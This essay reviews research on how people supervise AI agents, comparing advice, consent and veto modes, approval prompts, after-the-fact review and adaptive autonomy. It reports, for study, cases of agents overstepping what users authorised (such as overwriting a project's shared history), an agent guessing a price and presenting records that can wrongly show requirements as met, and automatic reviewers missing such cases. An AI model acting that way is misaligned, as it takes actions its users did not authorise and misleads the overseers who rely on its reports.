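Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how Claude Code users changed their supervision as they gained experience. A turn here is the time from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

| | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action ran without manual approval | about 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | over 40% (around 750 sessions) |
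| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets the difference between newer and experienced users as a change of strategy, not a loss of interest. Newer users consent to actions one by one and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users shift to a veto, letting the agent run and stepping in when something needs correcting.

The explanation is plausible, but the figures don't show that the vetoes work. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or a correction in 32% of cases. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. A higher interruption rate therefore shows that users are present, but not whether they notice a harmful action in time. The typical turn lasted 45 seconds, which a person can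 easily watch. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, and few people would follow all of that.

The figures also come from a period when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. Part of the trend may be due to people finding the setting they had already wanted, or to less satisfied users who stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions.

Many people avoid approval prompts without choosing another way to supervise the agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which can do almost anything. Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. In Kiro, 13.4% of sessions started with all tools trusted. Frequent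 prompts may therefore protect careful users but lead others to turn prompts off entirely.

Agents can also stop themselves. On complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of these stops and sought approval in 11%. Such questions can prevent a misunderstanding, but only when the agent recognises that it is unsure.

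### Checking the record afterwards

A person who lets an agent run can still check what it did if they can understand the record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this using Magentic-UI, a system whose agent operates a web browser. The system lists the agent's plan and every action, with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

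In the first study, people used the agent with all its controls, so they could edit the plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. Even so, 5 of 10 completed attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers were wrong, as were 10 of 12 attempts to calculate the savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent had guessed a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. Three people noticed the guess, but none of them reached the correct answer. Participants found the record long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

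The second study tested three shorter summaries of finished tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each summary was used with different tasks, which could explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but a reasonable process can still include an error such as a misread price.

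For the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full record and linked each item to the relevant screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half of the answers were wrong by design.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
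| Average time when people identified a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second row follow from the published averages. People missed as many errors with the new display as with the old one. Accuracy rose slightly because people accepted two correct answers that they had rejected with the old display.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that people identified wrong answers 0.65 standard deviations faster, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.54 faster to 0.12 slower. People's confidence in wrong answers they had accepted rose by 0.85 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88. With so few people, both effects could be much smaller than these estimates. Accuracy changed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers do not consider meaningful.

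The extra confidence may have come from the green check marks beside completed requirements. The researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's own account. This made the account easier to read, but if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display still showed a check mark.

Participants could also search the web and had about five minutes per answer, so many redid the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

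### Should agents ask only before consequential actions?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents wear down the people who supervise them. Users have to pursue their own goals while authorising actions, judging results and foreseeing side effects, and agents produce plans and results faster than anyone can read them. After repeated prompts, users approve actions without scrutiny. Over time, people who hand over a task also practise it less and lose the skill needed to spot errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, approvals from tired users will reward agents for plans that are easy to skim and accept.

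The first part of the argument fits the falling refusal rate among the coding testers. The loss of skill is less certain for agents, because much of the evidence comes from other kinds of automation and AI assistance. The feedback loop is possible, but nobody has tested it here.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi answer two objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it works. The second is that better records and explanations will solve the problem. They agree that these are necessary, but reply that reading an explanation takes the same attention that long supervision uses up. The Magentic-UI results support this second reply, since the improved display did not reduce the number of errors people missed.

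The usual reply to the overload argument is to ask less often. Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can approve every action in a long sequence, and recommend matching human checkpoints to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Requirements can then loosen as an agent proves reliable. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi largely agree. They propose limiting what an agent may do without approval, adding explicit checks before consequential steps, and reviewing finished work in batches. They also think supervisors need breaks, regular practice without AI, and planted errors that test whether they are paying attention.

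Selective prompts could save users much attention. Trębacz and colleagues found that 720 of 10,000 sampled Codex actions inside OpenAI would have prompted the user under manual approval, but only three did with the automatic reviewer. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible. An agent that asked only about those would prompt the user about 8 times per 1,000 actions, compared with 158 for Kiro. The user could then give each prompt roughly 20 times as much attention.

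People may not use that attention well, however. In Yan's automatic mode, they saw the same seven excessive actions among 10 prompts instead of 18, and approved slightly more of those actions. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so this is weak evidence against selective prompts. The coding test gives more reason for doubt, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Fewer prompts might prevent the later decline, but people would still need to understand each command.

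Someone or something must also decide which actions need a prompt. If a dangerous action is wrongly allowed without one, the person can't correct the mistake because they never see the action. Auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. In an earlier Anthropic evaluation, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. In the cases it missed, the classifier had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. For example, a request to "clean up" a set of code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

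Users know better than any reviewer what they meant to authorise. An approval prompt would therefore be most useful when an action is hard to reverse and the user's request doesn't clearly cover it. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

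## Which mode suits which task, and should it change during the work?

Veto suits urgent decisions that people can easily reverse. Advice and consent suit slower decisions that nobody can undo, because a mistake would do more harm than the delay from checking. Changing the mode during the work could combine the speed of veto with the checking that advice and consent allow, but the evidence that it improves results is weak, and people may lose track of whether the machine will act without their approval.

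### Better while it works, worse when it fails

More automation tends to help people while it works and to leave them worse off when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) base the claim on their earlier meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation ("DOA").

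The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and checked whether results rose or fell as automation increased. A correlation of 1 means results rose with every step, −1 means they fell with every step, and 0 means there was no trend.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
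| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |

The gain in routine performance has the strongest statistical evidence (p < 0.001). The loss after a breakdown is also significant (p = 0.03), while the other two results are borderline. These correlations show the direction of an effect but not its size, so a small loss can count as much as a large one. "Broke down" means that the aid stopped working altogether. The researchers counted following a wrong recommendation as a loss of awareness.

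The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the effect with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and found no support for it. Wickens and colleagues reply that the failure was a stuck valve in the plant, while the computerised procedures that helped the operators kept working. A working aid should help people deal with a broken valve, so the study didn't test what happens when the aid itself fails. Jamieson and Skraaning answered in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

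The objection about the valve is convincing, but it only removes evidence against the effect. It doesn't show that experienced operators suffer from the effect, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for real work.

### Where does the loss begin?

According to the meta-analysis, losses in performance after a breakdown grew sharply once automation went beyond analysing a situation and began recommending what to do. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. That would mean the loss starts with advice, before consent or veto.

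This finding is weaker than it appears from the number because, judging by the individual results, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and in one of those two the loss began later.

For that experiment, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*) had 56 engineering students look after a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, the students had to find the cause, order the right repair and keep the air safe for the minute the repair took. One group of 14 had no aid, and the other three had an aid that diagnosed the fault. For one of these three groups the aid did nothing more, for another it also listed the actions to take (advice), and for the third it carried out those actions once the student confirmed them (consent).

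Everyone worked by hand in the first of five 40-minute blocks. The three groups then had their aids for three blocks and returned to manual work in the last.

| | Diagnosis only | Advice | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to order the correct repair | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Time with oxygen outside the safe range | 143 s | 138 s | 103 s |
| Students who followed a wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

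While the aid worked, students in the consent mode did best, and their workload fell the most. They ordered repairs about eight seconds sooner than the others, although all three aids gave the same diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues think these students checked the diagnosis less, and these students did skip more steps when a check was laborious. The other students also had to pick the repair from a menu, which may explain part of the difference.

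When the students returned to manual work, those who had used consent controlled the oxygen slightly worse than in the first block, while the other two aided groups had improved with practice. The difference was significant when those two groups were combined. The consent group could still diagnose faults as well as before, so they seem to have missed practice only in the part of the job that the aid had done for them. In this experiment, the loss of skill appeared with consent but not with advice.

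But all three aids did harm when they were wrong. In the fourth block, the aid gave one wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Without an aid, 13 of 14 students identified the same fault correctly. The differences between the three aids amount to one or two students. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to spot the error. Students who followed the diagnosis spent less time on each reading than students who rejected it, so these eleven probably didn't take in what they saw.

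Manzey and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments in which inaccurate aids did more harm when they recommended an action. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had pilots deal with ice on an aircraft. Inaccurate aids led to worse decisions than no aid, especially when the aid recommended a response instead of only reporting where the ice was. Rovira and others (2007) found a similar pattern in a military command task.

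More automation does not always make people check less. Lorenz and others (2002), using an earlier version of the life-support simulation, compared an aid that gave advice with one that acted unless the person vetoed it. People with the veto spent more time checking diagnoses and did better after a complete breakdown. But the veto came with a fixed time for checking, and practice had a strong effect, so the result is hard to interpret.

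These experiments suggest that people can be misled as soon as a machine offers a diagnosis or recommendation, and that their manual skills may start to decline in consent mode. None of them compared consent directly with veto, so they can't show whether moving from consent to veto causes a further loss.

Seeing an aid fail may help people catch its later mistakes in any mode. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 88 students the consent aid. At the end, nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail at the start. This difference was statistically significant, unlike the differences between the three aids.

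### When does each mode cost least?

A simple comparison adds up three costs for each case:

cost per case = cost of the person's time + (chance of an uncorrected error × cost of the error) + cost of the delay

All the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a recommender is right 95% of the time, a minute of the person's time costs $1, and the modes work like this:

| | Advice | Consent | Veto |
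|---|---|---|---|
| Person's time per case | 3 min | 2 min | 0.5 min |
| Final decisions that are wrong | 3% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Delay before the decision takes effect | 12 min | 10 min | None |

In the urgent case, a security program detects a possible virus on an office computer and proposes disconnecting it from the network. A mistake costs only $50, because a technician can reconnect the computer, but each minute of delay costs $2, because the virus may spread. In the slow case, a program selects old medical records for permanent deletion. A mistake costs $10,000, and each minute of delay costs one cent.

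| Cost per case | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a computer (urgent, reversible) | $28.50 | $23.75 | $3.00 |
| Deleting records (slow, irreversible) | $303.12 | $352.10 | $500.50 |

For the computer, consent costs $2 for the person's time, $1.75 for errors and $20 for the delay. Veto avoids the delay, so it is by far the cheapest. For the records, errors account for nearly the whole cost, so the mode with the fewest errors is the cheapest.

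Consent can be the cheapest mode when the stakes are moderate. With these figures and no cost of delay, it is cheapest when a mistake costs between $100 and $200.

The ranking of advice and consent is less certain than the gap between either of them and veto, because it depends on an invented difference of half a percentage point in errors. In the drone experiment, people scored higher under consent than under advice. If the same were true of deleting records, consent would be both quicker and more accurate, leaving no reason to choose advice.

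The best mode also depends on how accurate the recommender is. If people kept correcting the same share of its mistakes, advice would remain the cheapest mode for deleting records until the recommender's error rate fell to about 1 in 1,000. Veto would become cheapest at about 1 in 1,900, because a person's time would then cost more than the mistakes it prevented.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model of people who double-count information the AI has already used. Above some level of AI ability, the AI alone does better than the person does with or without its help. If the two rely on largely the same information, the AI reaches that level as soon as it is better than the person. Training or displays that help people recognize which information the AI has already used would raise the level.

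The formula leaves out what happens if the recommender breaks down and people have to do the work by hand. Designers could add the chance of a breakdown multiplied by the extra harm caused by people being out of practice. This addition would count against consent and veto in work such as running a life-support system, but would hardly matter for sorting email.

The name of the mode is also a poor guide to how good the person's control is. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) proposes scoring a system's level of automation from 0 to 1 on three measures. The first is 0 if the person decides, 0.5 if the person approves and 1 if the system decides. The other two measure how hard the system is to override and how slowly its failures come to light. The highest of the three is the overall score, so a consent system that scores 0.9 for slow detection would count as almost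 fully automated.

Urgent, irreversible decisions, such as firing an air-defence missile, are the hardest to assign to a mode. If delay and error would both do serious harm, changing the mode mostly reduces the risk of one by increasing the risk of the other, and giving the recommender and the operator better information may help more.

### What do people prefer?

People's preferences partly follow the same logic. In the survey mentioned earlier, most of the 206 airline pilots favoured consent, but their preference moved towards veto when time pressure or workload was high or the task was less critical. Their caution about automation had some basis in experience, since 78% said it had surprised them at least once. Many thought overriding it was too easy, too difficult, or both at different times.

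People outside aviation also become more reluctant as an AI gains control. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people in the United States and Britain how three AI advisors responded to everyday dilemmas. The participants then considered new tasks, such as apologising to someone or screening job applicants, and chose which advisor, if any, they would use.

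| What the AI would do | Choices that refused all three advisors |
|---|---|
| Give advice | 12% |
| Draft a message for the person to review | 27% |
| Act on the person's behalf | 38% |

The comparison between advice and action is the most reliable, because both covered the same six tasks. They differed by 26 percentage points (95% confidence interval 20 to 32). Drafting involved replies to friends who wanted advice, and this different situation may explain some of the 27%.

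People refused to let the AI act about as often for personal tasks (37%) as for tasks that mainly affected others (40%). In most cases, they were still willing to let one of the advisors act. The study does not describe any chance to stop the AI, so people might be more willing to let it act if they had a veto.

All these choices were hypothetical, and participants did not see how the advisors would handle the new tasks. The study therefore measures willingness to hand over a task and can't show which arrangement would work best. The pilot survey has the same limitation.

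The mode people prefer may not be the one they perform best with. In the drone experiment, people rated veto no more effective than manual work, although they scored higher with it. Someone may also have good reasons to choose a slower mode, such as knowing they will be blamed for a mistake. If designers ignore preferences, people may switch the safeguards off, as some users of coding agents do.

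### An agent that changes its own level

An agent could ask for consent when it is unsure and act by itself when it is confident or time is short. Salikutluk and colleagues (2024), in *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace Setting*, tested this idea in a computer game. A person and a simulated robot worked in an office, filing folders and shelving books for five points each and throwing away rubbish for one point per piece.

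The person and the robot had to cooperate because only the person could pick up documents and only the robot could fetch the labels for them. New boxes arrived during the game, but the team lost a delivery if nobody answered the doorbell in time. The person could not always see the doorbell because the screen showed only what was in front of their character.

The researchers assigned ten people to each of five versions of the robot, and everyone played three eight-minute rounds. People could give the robot commands in every version.

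| Robot's autonomy | What the robot did when a change of action seemed useful | Average score | Commands per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Waited for a command | 206 | 30 |
| Low | Asked the person what to do | 197 | 31 |
| Moderate | Suggested an action and waited for approval | 203 | 19 |
| High | Changed its action and told the person | 211 | 16 |
| Adaptive | Moved between these levels | 220 | 17.5 |

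The moderate level resembles consent. The high level resembles veto, because the robot acted by itself but the person could still redirect it.

The adaptive robot followed fixed rules. It answered the doorbell without asking whenever it could. If it was confident about which colour of label the person needed, it brought that label; otherwise it asked. It made a suggestion only when it wanted the person to do something differently. The researchers based these rules on how confident the robot was, how bad a failure would be, what the person seemed to be doing, which of the two was better at the task, and whether the person would have to change plans.

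Salikutluk and colleagues conclude that teams performed best with the adaptive robot, which had the highest average score, but none of the differences in score were statistically significant. The adaptive robot's lead over the high level was only about a quarter of the standard deviation (the spread of scores) in either group, which could easily be chance with ten people in each.

Teams accepted significantly more deliveries with the adaptive and high levels than with the other three. The researchers report no significant difference between those two, so the benefit seems to come from letting the robot answer the door, which doesn't require a changing level. They also report significantly less communication overall at the high level than at the adaptive level, but their totals for these two levels are lower than their counts of commands, so the size of this difference is unclear.

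Asking people worked poorly when they were busy. They responded to only 27% of the low-autonomy robot's questions, and some said they had missed its messages because they were concentrating on their own work. People using the moderate-autonomy robot wanted it to do routine jobs, such as answering the door, without asking for approval. People using the high-autonomy robot complained mainly that it sometimes brought the wrong label.

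Wrong labels did little damage, since people could prepare a different document or request another label. The researchers point out that the game had few opportunities for serious mistakes. An adaptive agent might be more useful where some mistakes are serious, because choosing when to ask would then matter more.

Other evidence on adaptive systems is hard to combine. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) reviewed 50 works in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* and found the research scattered across separate topics, including how systems sense a situation, estimate their own uncertainty and divide tasks.

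### Losing track of the mode

Switching between consent and veto reverses what happens if the person does nothing. Someone who thinks an agent is waiting for approval may take a break while it goes ahead. Someone who thinks it will act by itself may leave it waiting for hours for an answer. The first mistake is usually more dangerous, because the person believes nothing can happen without their approval.

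Aviation accidents show how badly people can misjudge an automated system's mode, although these cases involve autopilot functions, not switches between consent and veto. Olson describes an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew tried to set a descent angle of 3.0 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode and treated the entry as a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. In 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. The pilots kept trying to land while the autopilot tried to climb, and the crash killed 264 people.

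Those crews had trouble even though one of the changes began with a pilot's action. According to Olson, mode errors often occur when the software changes mode without a command or when the display doesn't attract the pilot's attention. An AI agent that chose its own mode could create both problems.

Salikutluk and colleagues limited their robot to four levels because they thought people would struggle to keep adjusting to ten. They do not report whether people knew which level was active, so we can't tell from their experiment how often people lost track.

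Clearer displays might help. NASA lecture slides on the lumberjack effect say that transparent automation can help people follow what is going on, which reduces the problems they have when it fails. The meta-analysis of 18 experiments found no sign that the type of display mattered, but it had too few experiments to rule out a benefit.

A safer design would tie the mode to the type of action and keep that rule fixed. For example, an office agent could always answer the door by itself and always ask before it deletes a file. People could learn this rule once. If whether the agent asked before deleting a file depended on its confidence, they would have to check the mode each time.

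People can also choose the checkpoints before the work starts. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes an AI research system with seven settings, from full automation to approval at every stage. In one, the system pauses only after screening the literature, after designing the experiment and for a final quality review. A researcher who picks this setting knows where the system will wait and can leave it alone in between.

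If the mode for a given type of action has to change, the person should confirm any move from consent to veto. Moving from veto to consent is safer to automate, because the worst result is usually a delay, but the agent still has to tell the person that it is now waiting for approval. In urgent work, even that delay can be harmful, and the person suddenly asked for help may have stopped following the task.
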